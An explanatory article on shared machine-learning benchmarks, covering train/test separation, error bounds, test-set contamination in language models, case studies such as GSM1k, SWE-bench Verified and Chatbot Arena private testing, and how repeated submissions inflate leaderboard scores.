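# Separating training, testing and scoring in shared machine-learning benchmarks

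## How a shared benchmark works and what its score means

A machine-learning benchmark is a fixed test for comparing models. A model is a program that learns its behaviour from examples instead of following rules written by a programmer. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (Freiesleben and Zezulka, 2025) divides a benchmark into four parts: a problem that specifies what to predict, a dataset split into a training part and an evaluation part, a metric that turns predictions into a number, and a public leaderboard that ranks models by that number. Its example is MNIST, a collection of small grey images of handwritten digits. The problem is to identify the digit, and the metric is accuracy, the share of images that a model gets right.

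People outside research now act on benchmark scores. The computer scientist Moritz Hardt notes in an essay for the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems that chief executives tell shareholders how their company's model did on MMLU, a multiple-choice test with 14,042 college-level questions. The US General Services Administration has an agreement with the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), under which the center will support AI evaluation during federal procurement, according to NIST. When it asked for comments on a draft in August 2026, NIST (2026) named business decision-makers and procurement specialists among the users of evaluation reports, along with researchers and technical staff. Scientists also rely on benchmarks. The protein-structure models that earned John Jumper and Demis Hassabis a Nobel Prize in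 2024 had substantially outperformed all earlier methods on the CASP challenge.

### The path of one submission

The Netflix Prize, which ran from October 2006 to September 2009, is a large example of the usual arrangement. According to the textbook chapter *Datasets*, Netflix published roughly 100 million ratings that its subscribers had given to 17,770 films, kept about three million more secret, and offered a million dollars for predicting the secret ones. Netflix was the organiser, the party that holds the test data, sets the rules and runs the scoring. Each of the 5,169 competing teams was an entrant, meaning a person, team or company that submits a model.

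An entrant began with the published ratings, which formed the training set, the examples with answers that entrants may use to build a model. Training means adjusting the model's internal numbers until its predictions fit the known answers, and nearly anything is allowed at this stage. The entrant then ran the model on cases whose ratings Netflix had kept secret and sent in the predictions. Netflix compared them with the secret ratings, computed a score and published the ranking.

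Netflix split the secret ratings into two halves. The general terms for these are the leaderboard set and the final test set. Netflix used the leaderboard set to update the rankings during the competition, so entrants could see their position, change their models and submit again. They made 44,014 submissions in all. Netflix used the final test set to choose the winner and gave entrants no scores on it during the competition. The freeze is the point between leaderboard scoring and final testing after which entrants may no longer change a submitted model, its code or its settings.

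| Part of the data | What entrants learn from it | When the organiser scores on it | Size in the Netflix Prize |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training set | Everything, answers included | Never | About 100 million ratings |
| Leaderboard set | A score for each submission | Throughout the competition | About 1.5 million ratings |
| Final test set | Nothing until the final ranking | Once, after the freeze | About 1.5 million ratings |

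Entrants who submit predictions need the test questions, so the organiser can hide only the answers. If entrants submit the model itself, the organiser can hide the questions too, but then has to run the model. The software that does this is called a harness. It feeds test items to the model, collects the answers and scores them. Engineers at the AI developer Anthropic use the term for the infrastructure that runs an evaluation from end to end, including the instructions and tools that a model receives.

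The harness needs particular scrutiny with language models, because the wording of a prompt or the number of permitted attempts can change the score. Anyone who adjusts those settings while watching the test results is fitting to the test, even if the model never changes. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), guidance for outside evaluators from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, calls this "one of the most common and consequential mistakes" in tuning such settings. The network, which brings together nine countries and the European Union, recommends a three-way split here too: two to five items for exploring by hand and, as a rule of thumb, 70 to 80% of the items for tuning and 20 to 30% for the reported result. It says evaluators should not look at this last set until they have finished tuning.

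An organiser can separate the data, the times when the data are visible, and the people who control the data. MNIST separates only the data. Anyone can download its 60,000 training images and 10,000 test images, including the answers, at any time. The Netflix Prize also separated the times, but it did less to separate the people, since one company owned the data, ran the scoring and paid the prize.

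A programme that NIST launched in July 2026 separates the people involved more thoroughly. Under NIST's *AI Technology Evaluation (AITE) Overview & Road Map* (2026), data providers contribute datasets that nobody else can access, and model providers submit models. NIST runs the tests as a neutral third party and publishes the scores with measures of uncertainty. The programme opened with three tests and results from a single model, so it has no track record yet.

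### When a score estimates accuracy on new cases

Suppose a model answers 430 of 500 questions correctly. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Validity* points out that people report this score because they expect it to generalize beyond those questions. They want to know the model's true accuracy, the share it would get right across all cases of the same kind, including those nobody has collected. NIST's *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* calls this "generalized accuracy" and uses "benchmark accuracy" for performance on the particular questions in the test.

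Accuracy on the training set is not a valid estimate of accuracy on new examples, as the one-nearest-neighbour method shows. This method labels an image by finding the most similar image in the training set and copying its label. An image from the training set is most similar to itself, so the method makes no errors on its own training set unless identical images have different labels. Hardt and Recht (2021) report in *Patterns, Predictions, and Actions* that it mislabelled 47.5% of the test characters in an early collection of handwritten letters and digits. This is an extreme case of overfitting, in which a method fits accidental features of its training examples and so scores better on them than on new ones.

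Fresh examples solve this problem if, as Freiesleben and Zezulka explain, they are independent of the model, drawn independently from a single population, and numerous enough. The need for a single population is easy to miss. The handwriting data that MNIST was made from did not meet it, because census employees had written the training digits and high-school students the test digits. MNIST's creators mixed the two groups before splitting the data again. Even when a test meets every condition, "true accuracy" means accuracy on examples from the same population, so a model could do well on MNIST and still do badly on handwriting from another country.

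The condition that matters most for how an organiser runs a benchmark is that the model is independent of the test examples. The textbook *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty* (2025) explains this with a biased coin. When a fixed model is tested on an example drawn at random from the population, it is right with some probability p, which is by definition its true accuracy. The probability is the same for each new draw, whatever the earlier results. A test of n examples therefore amounts to n flips of a coin that lands heads with probability p, and the score is the fraction of heads. On average that fraction equals p, so the score is an unbiased estimate of the true accuracy, though it may be too high or too low on any particular test.

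### How far a score can stray

One flip of the coin has variance p(1 − p). Averaging n independent flips divides the variance by n, and the square root of the result is the standard error, the typical distance between the score and the true accuracy:

standard error = √( p(1 − p) / n )

For n = 10,000, the size of MNIST's test set, the standard error at a true accuracy of 50% is √(0.25 / 10,000) = 0.005, or half a percentage point. At 90% it falls to 0.3 points. The 500-question test above is much less precise, with a standard error of about 1.6 points at 86%.

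A typical distance leaves open how likely a large error is. Hoeffding's inequality puts a ceiling on that probability, for every value of p and every n:

Pr( |score − true accuracy| > d ) ≤ 2 exp(−2nd²)

For an error of more than two points on 10,000 examples, d is 0.02 and the exponent is −2 × 10,000 × 0.0004 = −8, so the probability is at most 2 exp(−8), or about 0.0007. At 50% accuracy, two points is four standard errors, and the usual bell-curve approximation gives a probability of roughly 0.00006. The bound is about ten times higher because Hoeffding's simple formula leaves out a factor that shrinks the true probability. The bound is even looser at accuracies far from 50%, because scores then vary less.

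We can also choose the risk and solve the formula for d. For a 5% risk, *Performance uncertainty in medical image analysis* (2026) derives a margin of about 1.358/√n on either side of the score, which is 1.4 points for 10,000 examples and 6 points for 500. Leaderboards often rank models on much smaller differences. When two models answer the same questions, the chance selection of those questions affects both scores, so the comparison between them can be more precise than these margins imply. Even so, a lead of a few tenths of a point on a small test is weak evidence that one model is better.

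These margins apply to a model's true accuracy across the wider population of cases. If someone wants to know only how the model does on one fixed list of questions, the chance involved in selecting those questions doesn't matter, and NIST's statisticians find that the simple formula then overstates the uncertainty.

Neither formula depends on how the model works. The same guarantee applies to a neural network with billions of adjustable numbers and to a simple rule, and the organiser doesn't need to understand either. This is a large part of why the method is so useful, but it also means the guarantee relies almost entirely on the assumption that the model was fixed without reference to the test examples.

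### The step that fails

An entrant who obtained the 10,000 test answers could build a model that looks them up and guesses on everything else. The model would score 100% on the test, although its true accuracy on new two-way questions would be 50%. Hoeffding's bound, applied naively, would put the probability of an error that large at no more than 2 exp(−5,000), which is almost zero, and the standard error calculated from a score of 100% would be exactly zero.

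The algebra is correct, but the argument assigned probability p to each flip, which is valid only for examples drawn without regard to the model. When an example was used to build the model, the probability of a right answer is whatever the entrant made it, here 1. A bigger test would not help, because the entrant could look up those answers too.

Dependence can also arise without copying. The same textbook describes an analyst who trains several versions of a nearest-neighbour model, scores them all on held-out examples and keeps the best. Each version's score is unbiased taken alone, but the winner's score is biased because the analyst chose it for doing well on those examples, which was partly luck. The analyst can fix this by scoring the winner on a further set that played no part in the choice. But if the analyst dislikes that result, tries a neural network instead, sees a better result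 on the same set and adopts the network, then that set has also played a part in a choice. The network's score on it is biased, even if the analyst still calls it a test set. Splitting the data is therefore insufficient without a freeze, because examples are fresh only with respect to decisions that people made before seeing any results on them.

Researchers knew of the danger early. Bill Highleyman and Louis Kamentsky produced the collection of letters and digits mentioned above at Bell Labs around 1959, by scanning 1,800 characters by 50 writers. Woody Bledsoe, at Sandia Labs, received a copy on punch cards, trained on 40 of the writers and tested on the other 10. Hardt and Recht think this may be the first use of a train-test split. In a 1973 textbook on pattern classification, Richard Duda and Peter Hart warned against refining a classifier through repeated tests on the same data, which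 they called "training on the testing data". The statisticians Trevor Hastie, Robert Tibshirani and Jerome Friedman later advised keeping the test set in a "vault" until the end of the analysis.

Machine learning instead came to reuse shared datasets, because drawing new data for every comparison is expensive. A public repository at the University of California, Irvine, and a US defence programme on speech recognition made this normal in the late 1980s. *AI Competitions Provide the Gold Standard for Empirical Rigor in GenAI Evaluation* (Sculley, Cukierski and colleagues, 2025) describes the shortcut that became standard, in which researchers drew one training set and one test set, and everyone used that pair from then on. Any laboratory could then repeat any other's comparison exactly, but the test examples were no longer fresh. Hardt's essay says that statistics prescribed locking test sets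 away, while practitioners put them on the internet for everyone to use. In his account, the resulting rankings held up better than theory gave any reason to expect, at least while models learned only from the training sets that came with the benchmarks. Language models now train on huge, barely curated collections of web pages, and the people who score them generally cannot know what those pages contained.

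## What goes wrong when test data are seen before the model is fixed

A lookup table of the test answers is the extreme case, with a perfect score and no ability behind it. An entrant who knows an auditor's data in advance can pass an audit in the same way. In practice exposure is usually partial: a model has memorised some of the test items and has to work out the rest. Suppose it has memorised a share c of them, and its true accuracy on unseen items is a. It then gets every memorised item right, plus a fraction a of the others:

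score = c + (1 − c)a

A model with a true accuracy of 60% that has memorised the answers to 20% of the test items scores 0.20 + 0.80 × 0.60 = 68%. In general, memorising a fraction c of the answers raises the score of a model with true accuracy a by c(1 − a), because a memorised answer helps only on items the model would otherwise have got wrong. Weaker models therefore gain more, with the same 20% adding 14 points at a true accuracy of 30% but only 2 points at 90%. Memorisation can also change rankings. A 60% model that has memorised half the answers scores 80% and beats an unexposed model whose true accuracy is 75%.

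The formula assumes that the memorised items are about as hard as the rest, and that the model always reproduces a stored answer. If it does so only half the time, c has to be halved. Anyone who knew c could solve for a, the true accuracy, but hardly anyone knows c.

### How seen data raise a score

| Route | What the entrant must have seen | Does it take intent? |
|---|---|---|
| Storing the answers | Test questions with their answers | No |
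| Training on reworded items | The same content in other words or another language | No |
| Labelling test inputs by hand | Test questions only | Yes |
| Adapting to unlabelled inputs | Test questions, or just statistics about them | No |
| Choosing settings that suit the test | Scores on the test, or its format and marking rules | No |

Contamination is the presence of test examples, or close variants of them, in a model's training data. Storing answers and training on reworded items are both forms of it. Both can happen unintentionally, because a model is trained on whatever text its developers collected, including files they never looked at.

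An organiser who releases the test questions but hides the answers relies on entrants being unable to produce the answers themselves. If the MNIST test labels had been secret, one person could still have labelled all 10,000 digits by hand in under six hours, at two seconds each, and trained on the result. The Netflix test set was safer because nobody can tell by looking at the test data what a particular subscriber thought of a film.

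Entrants can also exploit test inputs without labelling them. Sculley and colleagues collected examples from Kaggle, a platform that hosts machine-learning competitions. In an earthquake-prediction contest, a few teams gained an advantage from a research paper that included summary statistics and a graph of the test set. In a contest on detecting alien radio signals, the organisers had processed the files in order of class and left the timestamps on, so the timestamps revealed each file's class. They had also generated the artificial signals at a lower numerical precision than the real background, which shifted the averages just enough to separate the two. A model can pick up such a difference without its makers noticing, and Sculley and colleagues say that teams exploit these leaks "knowingly or unknowingly". Adapting to unlabelled inputs is legitimate if the model will also see a whole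 batch of cases before answering when people use it; otherwise the score applies only to the batch used in the test.

Test settings can affect scores more than any of this. *A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English* (Droste, Fitzek and colleagues, 2026) describes Soofi S, a language model built by a German consortium. Soofi S scored 9.8 on a set of 500 mathematics problems under the first test configuration. It scored 79.4 after the developers raised the length limit from 1,024 to 4,096 tokens (word fragments) and removed an instruction that cut answers off early. The correction was fair because the old settings had truncated solutions before the final answer and the developers re-tested every model under the new ones. It would have been unfair to choose the settings by their test scores, which entrants can do even when they see only the scores.

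Angulo, Yeste and Espinos-Morato (2026), in *Benchmark Contamination*, sort contamination by the safeguard it defeats and conclude that a private test set prevents only exposure to the items themselves, copied or reworded. It doesn't help if the training data contain the published case reports from which experts wrote the questions, or the outcome that a question asks the model to predict. Nor does it help if the model has practised on so many questions of one pattern that it can skip the intended reasoning. Their scheme also includes answers that a model finds during the test run, which is a problem of access to the answer key. The categories are hard to apply consistently, and when two outside coders used the scheme on 29 documents, their agreement had a median of 0.21 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

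### Why web text blurs the line

Netflix knew exactly what it had left out of its training set, but developers of language models assemble their own training sets, largely from the web. Soofi S was trained on about 27 trillion tokens, far more than anyone could read. Public test questions get into such a collection through copies of the benchmark's files and through blog posts, teaching materials and worked solutions that discuss the questions.

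Sculley and colleagues report that every major language model they tested showed detailed knowledge of standard Kaggle test datasets. They propose treating an evaluation as leaked once anyone has posted it online or sent it to a model over the network. This rule would exclude most of the benchmarks that developers quote.

Test items can also enter the training data after the first stage of training on raw text, when developers fine-tune a model on questions with worked answers. Many of these collections borrow from existing benchmarks. Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, searched the training data of Olmo 3, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI. One of the fine-tuning sets contained at least 49.5% of the test set of ZebraLogic, a logic-puzzle benchmark on which the Olmo team had reported scores. The team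 had filtered its data for test items but missed these, and has since fixed the error. Outsiders could not have run this search on a model whose training data are secret.

### GSM1k, a fresh copy of an old test

GSM8K, which OpenAI released in 2021, contains about 8,500 school mathematics word problems. By mid-2024 the top models scored above 95% on it, but it was unclear how much of their performance came from memorization. Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024) tried to find out in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* by having people write a new version of the test.

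To build GSM1k, annotators read three GSM8K problems and, without help from any language model, wrote new ones that took the same number of steps to solve. Other annotators then solved each problem without seeing the intended answer, and the team threw out any problem on which the two answers differed. Of 2,108 drafts, 1,205 remained after this check, a quality audit and a final selection that matched the size of the answers to GSM8K's.

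A lower score on the new test suggests memorisation only if the two tests are equally hard, so the team checked whether they were. Nineteen people tried to pick out the one GSM1k problem in a group of five and succeeded 21.8% of the time, when guessing would give 20%. Fourteen people solved an average of 4.07 problems from GSM8K and 4.36 from GSM1k in 15 minutes, so the new test was, if anything, slightly easier.

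The largest drop from GSM8K to GSM1k was 8 points in the paper's final version, though some secondary accounts give 13. At 80% accuracy the standard error on 1,205 problems is about 1.2 points, so a gap of one or two points could be chance, but a gap of 8 is hard to explain that way. Models in the Phi and Mistral families did worse on the new problems at almost every size. Models that assigned a higher probability to the text of GSM8K also tended to have larger gaps, with a squared rank correlation of 0.36, which suggests that memorisation was part of the cause. Memorisation clearly did not account for all of the affected models' success, since Phi-2 dropped 6 points and still solved more than half of the new problems.

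The strongest models of the time showed little or no gap. Zhang and colleagues suggested that either these models could solve the problems whether or not they had seen them, or their developers had filtered the training data more carefully. They leaned towards the first explanation, because Mistral Large was the only Mistral model without a gap and it seemed unlikely that the company had cleaned the data for that model alone. The partial-exposure formula also fits this explanation. A model with a true accuracy of 95% that had memorised half of GSM8K would score 97.5%, and a gap of 2.5 points is barely distinguishable from noise. So the missing gap is good evidence that these models could do school arithmetic, but it does little to show that they had never seen the test.

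Later authors have been more cautious about the gaps that did appear. *Excess Separability* (2026) notes that a gap would also arise if the matching had missed some dimension of difficulty, or if a model had overfitted to GSM8K's style of question without memorising any questions. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) likewise finds that the results support a concern about exposure but do not rule out other explanations. Researchers still use the test. *Residual Context Diffusion Language Models* (2026) reports drops of 2 to 7% for the SDAR-Chat models and takes them as a sign of contamination. That inference is weaker than it was in 2024, because Zhang and colleagues had committed to publishing GSM1k by June 2025, and a published test can end up in training data.

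### Three disclosures from 2026

On 23 February 2026 OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark it had released in August 2024, and advised other developers to stop too. The benchmark has 500 tasks, each taken from a real issue in one of 12 open-source Python projects. The model has to write a code change that passes hidden tests. The issues and their fixes were public from the start, in the kind of repository that developers train models on.

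OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes how the company checked whether models had already been exposed to the benchmark. For every task, GPT-5 questioned three other models, one each from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, for up to 15 turns, adjusting its approach as it went. Another model judged how much task-specific detail their answers contained, and for the strongest cases a further check confirmed that GPT-5's questions hadn't given the answer away. All three models reproduced the original fix or the exact wording of the task in some cases. Google's Gemini 3 Flash produced the task description and the fix, including line numbers, from little more than a task's ID.

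A second fault in the benchmark increased the effect of exposure on scores. OpenAI audited 138 tasks that one of its older models had not solved consistently, and found serious flaws in 59.4% of them. Often the hidden tests required a function name or feature that the task never mentioned. An unexposed model has almost no chance of solving such a task, so a is close to zero and each memorised fix adds nearly a full item to the score. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had considered almost impossible. On one of them, its written reasoning referred to the release in which the project had added the unmentioned parameter.

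This is convincing evidence that the models had seen some of the tasks, but OpenAI did not estimate how many points they gained as a result. The company recommended a successor, SWE-Bench Pro, where its probe had found fewer and milder cases. It withdrew that advice in July, when it estimated in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* that about 30% of SWE-Bench Pro's tasks were broken. Ganhotra (2026), in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*, objects that OpenAI published its findings without identifying the faulty tasks, so nobody else can recompute the scores on the sound ones.

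The second disclosure came from the makers of Soofi S. They had deliberately trained it on reworded practice questions from the training sets of 25 standard benchmarks. GPQA, a test of difficult science questions, has no training set. Its publishers distribute the whole test under the default label "train", and the consortium's software selected data by label, so reworded GPQA questions went into the training data in English and machine-translated German. People outside the project noticed them in the published dataset shortly after the model's release in July 2026.

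Droste and colleagues had tracked the model's scores during training and seen nothing odd. Its score on GPQA-Diamond, a subset of GPQA, rose smoothly from 32.3 to 43.4, while its score on HumanEval, a set of short programming problems, rose by 18.3 points over the same period. Some of the GPQA gain was presumably real, but measuring how much would require a second training run without the leaked questions. The consortium removed GPQA from its results, recalculated the averages for all the models it had compared, and now checks each dataset against a list of approved training sets. It also found that the same labelling error had let three other benchmarks into the training data, though it had reported no scores on those.

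Members of the project reasonably see the episode as an argument for openness, since outsiders could find the error only because the data were public (The Decoder, *German AI consortium releases Soofi S, an open 30B model*, 2026). The article also mentions a confirming evaluation on withheld questions, but Ellamind, the company that ran it, belongs to the consortium.

Cursor makes a coding tool and runs its own benchmark, CursorBench. It trained Grok 4.5, released on 8 July, jointly with SpaceXAI, which had recently acquired Cursor, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). In a footnote to *Introducing Grok 4.5*, Cursor disclosed that the training data had accidentally included an earlier snapshot of its own codebase, which gave the model an advantage on CursorBench. It called the exact impact "unclear". Cursor left the benchmark out of that announcement, removed the snapshot from the data for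 future models and said it was working on a larger update to the test. However, its product page for Grok 4.5 lists CursorBench among the results.

The footnote mentions the codebase but not the test questions, so this looks like exposure to source material, which keeping the questions secret does not prevent. Cursor also both ran the benchmark and entered it. Outsiders had no access to the training data and no way to find the problem, so the public knows about it only because Cursor chose to disclose it.

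### What contamination checks can detect

Developers who hold the training data usually search it for copied text. They break each test question into n-grams, or runs of n consecutive words, and look for the same runs in the training examples. *Rufus-Air* (2026) uses a typical procedure, which samples about 20 eight-word phrases from each test item and drops any training example that contains at least half of them. The search takes little compute and finds real problems, provided that developers run it on all the data. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) reports that 175 of 450 items in a logic test shared a 13-word run with the training data. The script that built the dataset had checked the other sources but skipped the one with the overlap, because the team assumed that it held only test material. Removing the shared items changed scores by 0.7 to 22.2 points, depending on the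 model version.

Searching for matching word sequences misses test questions that have been reworded. For example, "A farmer packs 12 eggs in each box and fills 9 boxes. How many eggs are there?" can become "Nine cartons hold a dozen eggs apiece. Find the total." The calculation and answer are the same, but the two versions have no two consecutive words in common. Spiesberger and colleagues collected pairs of test items and training examples with equivalent content, then applied the filters that developers have published. No single filter removed more than 6.5% of the pairs. All of them together removed 10.9% for CodeForces, a set of competition programming problems, and 0.6% for MBPP, a set of basic Python exercises.

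They found at least one such equivalent in Olmo 3's data for 76% of the CodeForces problems and for every MBPP problem. The MBPP figure is less alarming than it sounds because the exercises include tasks like flattening a nested list, and any large collection of code will contain solutions to those. They also counted a training example as equivalent if it solved a more general problem than the test item.

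Their training experiments are better evidence that rewording matters. They fine-tuned models on reworded versions of half of a benchmark and then tested them on both halves. On MuSR, a set of reasoning problems in story form, accuracy rose by about 20 points on both halves. They estimated that reworded items naturally make up 4 in 10,000 training examples, and at that rate accuracy on the left-out half still rose by 10 to 11 points. However, they had found no MuSR equivalents in the real training data, so this shows only that such a rate could raise scores, not that it raised Olmo 3's. The gain disappeared on a related benchmark, but that is a weak control because Olmo 3 scored close to chance there anyway.

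Developers can instead search by meaning, by comparing embeddings. An embedding is a list of numbers that represents a text's content, and texts with similar content get similar lists. *IronLLM* (2026) adds an embedding search to its n-gram check, but only for the fine-tuning data. One reason to stop there is computing time. Spiesberger and colleagues needed two days on eight high-end processors to embed the fine-tuning data and just 1% of the text from the earlier stages. Even among their closest matches, 15 to 40% were not equivalent questions, so a person or another model has to judge each pair.

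Without the training data, an investigator can study only how the finished model behaves. One way to do this is to reword the questions and check whether the score drops. In *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?*, Reddy M and Karmakar (2026) reworded 100 questions from MMLU and found an average drop of 7 points across six models when the new wording described things indirectly. With 100 questions, the standard error for a single model is about 5 points. GPT-4o wrote the new versions, and its own accuracy rose by almost 9 points on the plain paraphrases, so the drop could partly reflect the rewriting.

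Verbatim reproduction of test questions is much stronger evidence that a model saw them in training. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) tested four base models, which are language models not yet trained to follow instructions. Each model received a few solved examples and one test question, and could keep writing after it had answered. Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base then wrote out other questions from the same test, with the correct answers and in the original order. In one case it repeated a typing error from the original, "examble". It reproduced 96% of HumanEval and 80% of GSM8K in this way, while DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base reproduced 9% and 1%.

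The researchers then recalculated each model's average over 20 benchmarks, counting every reproduced item as wrong. ERNIE fell from 85.2 to 68.6 and from first place to last, while DeepSeek lost only 1.5 points. The adjusted scores are lower bounds, since a model might have solved some of the reproduced items without having seen them. On GSM8K, ERNIE's score fell from 91.2% to 17.2%, but the highest possible adjusted score was 19.9%, because the model had reproduced all the other items. The published figures imply that it got about 92% of the reproduced items right and about 86% of the rest. ERNIE had certainly been exposed to test items, but this may have added only a few points to its GSM8K score, unless it had also memorised items that it did not reproduce.

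That last possibility is real because the method counts only exact matches of question and answer. A model trained on reworded items, as Soofi S was, could pass with no matches. Fresh questions may also fail to reveal this kind of exposure. In the MuSR experiment, training on reworded items raised accuracy just as much on questions the model had never seen in any form. If the same holds elsewhere, scores on a new test that closely imitates an old one will be inflated too, and investigators will not find the gap they look for. Writing the questions after the freeze prevents copying but not this problem. Angulo and colleagues suggest fixing a set of changes to the questions before scoring, such as new names, different numbers or an irrelevant extra clause, and publishing scores on both the original and altered questions.

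## How repeated attempts inflate scores on a hidden test set

Scores can be too high even when no entrant has seen the test questions. Every score an organiser reports depends on the hidden answers, so an entrant who receives many scores learns something about those answers. The simplest way to exploit this is to submit many models and report only the best result. Entrants can gain much more through adaptive overfitting, using earlier scores on a test set to choose later submissions.

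### The best of many equal models

Suppose an entrant has 27 models, each with a true accuracy of 86%, and the organiser tests them all on 500 questions. Each score has a standard error of about 1.6 points, so some models will score above 86% by luck and others below. On average, the highest of the 27 scores will be roughly 89%, about two standard errors above the true accuracy. If the entrant publishes only that score, readers will think the model is about three points better than it is.

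The excess grows slowly with the number of models. If the errors are independent and follow a bell curve, the best of two equal models scores 0.56 standard errors too high on average, the best of ten 1.5, and the best of a thousand 3.2. For N models, the average excess never exceeds √(2 ln N) standard errors. A larger test reduces the excess by shrinking the standard error. With 10,000 questions, the best of the 27 models would score only 0.7 points too high on average.

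Models that answer the same questions rarely make independent errors. Luck that they share moves all their scores together, so it doesn't add to the inflation from picking the highest score. When the scores have a correlation of ρ, that inflation is multiplied by √(1 − ρ), so a correlation of 0.75 halves it. Models from one developer tend to make the same mistakes, so picking the best of them inflates the score less than a calculation that assumes independence suggests.

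In practice, the models also differ in quality, so picking the top scorer tends to find a model that really is better than the others. This is a legitimate use of a test. The top score is still too high on average, but only part of the model's lead is luck. The main dispute over selection on a public leaderboard was about how much of the lead was luck.

### Private testing on Chatbot Arena

Chatbot Arena is a website that ranks language models by popular vote. A visitor types a prompt, reads answers from two anonymous models and picks the better one. The site's operator, LMArena, turns these votes into scores with the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical method that gives each competitor a strength and predicts the winner of a contest from the difference in strengths. On the Arena's scale, a model with a 100-point lead over another wins about 64% of the votes between them.

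Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, reported that a few developers had been testing many unreleased models on the site and publishing only the results they liked. More than half of the team worked at Cohere, which has its own models on the leaderboard. They began investigating after one of those models seemed to appear in fewer contests than its rivals. Their data covered two million contests and 243 models from 42 developers. To identify the unreleased models, they also crawled about 5,800 contests between January and March 2025 and collected the anonymous models' responses about their identity.

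"The Leaderboard Illusion" attributed 27 privately tested model variants on Chatbot Arena to Meta, all in the month before it released its Llama 4 models, and 10 to Google. Meta had another 16 on the Arena's separate leaderboard for image tasks. The paper found none from academic laboratories. Developers did not have to publish a variant's score, so they could test many variants and release the best.

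The team could not see the private scores, so it estimated the benefit in other ways, including a simulation of a family of variants with an average score of 1200. The paper reports the result inconsistently, as a gain of about 100 points from 10 variants in one passage and about 50 points from 20 in another.

In a small experiment on the live site, the team also submitted the same model, Aya-Vision-8B, twice under different names. The two copies scored 1069 and 1052, with four other models ranked between them. Two different versions of a larger model, both of which had done well in Cohere's internal tests, scored 1097 and 1059, with nine models between them.

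A related problem arose in April 2025, when Meta advertised an LMArena leaderboard score for a different version of Llama 4 Maverick from the one it released to the public. Its announcement, which the programmer Simon Willison reproduced on his blog, gave a score of 1417 for an "experimental chat version" of the model. That version ranked second, behind Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, according to Digital Watch's *LMArena tightens rules after Llama 4 incident*. Users noticed that the public model lacked the expressive, emoji-filled style of the version on the leaderboard.

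LMArena then published more than 2,000 of the contests and said that Meta should have made it clearer that this was "a customized model to optimize for human preference". The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025) describes the answers in those contests as longer and more heavily formatted, with frequent emoticons. Meta had labelled the version experimental, but one model's score is not reliable evidence about a product that uses another model. It is unknown whether Meta chose this version because it scored highest among the 27.

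LMArena disputed much of the study. Its *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* says that any developer may test as many variants as the system can handle, under a policy that has been public since March 2024. It also says that LMArena had tested nine unreleased models for Cohere since January 2025, more than it had for OpenAI or xAI. Singh and colleagues maintain that only some developers knew they could test many variants.

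LMArena's technical note, *Feedback on Figure 7*, disputes the size of the effect. It objects that the simulated gain depends entirely on how much the variants differ, which Singh and colleagues chose arbitrarily, and that the simulation counts the discovery of a better model as bias, when "helping select the best model is part of a benchmark's job". In LMArena's own simulation with identical models, the best of 50 gained only about 11 points after 3,000 votes.

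A rough calculation supports LMArena's figure. Near an even contest, one point on the Arena's scale changes the probability of winning by about 0.144 percentage points. A model's share of n votes has a standard error of 0.5/√n, so its Arena score has a standard error of about 347/√n points, or 6.3 points after 3,000 votes. The best of 50 equal models should score about 14 points too high, and the best of 27 about 13. The gains of 50 to 100 points in the original simulation therefore mostly reflect real differences between the simulated variants.

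The bias can still affect rankings. LMArena correctly points out that the scores of the two identical Aya models had overlapping margins of error, so the difference between them was statistical noise. But a developer who can discard bad results benefits from this noise. Four models fell within a 17-point gap, so on a crowded leaderboard even a 13-point bias can move a model up several places.

LMArena's strongest point is that visitors keep voting after a model's release, and new votes carry no selection bias. If a developer picks a variant after 2,000 votes and the model then collects 2,000 more, a score based on all 4,000 votes has half the original bias. Counting only the votes cast after release would remove the selection bias completely. LMArena promised that if a developer had tested more than 10 variants in parallel, it would label the released model's score as provisional until the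 model had 2,000 new votes. Singh and colleagues wanted stricter rules, with a published limit such as three variants at a time and no option to withhold a score.

If a developer has tuned a model to voters' tastes, new votes do not correct its score. Private testing also gives developers access to visitors' prompts, and Singh and colleagues estimated that Google and OpenAI had each received about a fifth of all the data. When they raised the share of Arena data in a model's fine-tuning from zero to 70%, its win rate on ArenaHard rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. LMArena replied that ArenaHard is a fixed set of 500 prompts judged by a language model, so the result does not carry over directly to human votes. The experiment does show that such data can improve performance on one style of test with little benefit on other tasks.

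### Building a high score from random guesses

Selection uses each score once, to decide whether to keep a model. An entrant can extract far more by combining information from many scores. Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, demonstrated this with an attack that needs no model and no knowledge of the questions. Suppose a test has 10,000 yes-or-no questions and the organiser reports the score of every submission. A slightly stronger version of their attack works as follows:

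1. The attacker submits 400 lists of random answers. Each list scores close to 50%, with a standard error of half a point.
2. The attacker reverses every answer in each list that scored below 50%. A list that scored 49.6% now has 50.4% of its answers right. After this step, the lists average 50.4%.
3. For each question, the attacker takes the answer that most of the 400 lists give, and submits these majority answers as the final entry.

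The small advantage of 0.4 points per list adds up over the 400 lists in the vote. On a typical question, the expected number of correct votes is 201.6 out of 400, with a standard deviation of 10. That is 0.16 standard deviations above an even split, so the correct answer wins the vote about 56% of the time, and the final entry scores about 56% on the test. On new questions it would score 50%, because every answer in it came from a coin flip.

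For k submissions and n questions, the score is approximately

score ≈ 1/2 + (1/π) √(k/n)

as long as k is much smaller than n. Blum and Hardt's original version throws away the lists that score below half instead of reversing them. That leaves about 200 lists, and the vote scores about 54.5%. The inflation grows at the same rate in both versions.

Compare this with 400 models that their makers fixed before anyone saw a score. Hoeffding's bound limits the probability that one such model's score is off by more than d. The probability that at least one of k scores is off by that much is at most k times as large:

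Pr( any of k errors > d ) ≤ 2k exp(−2nd²)

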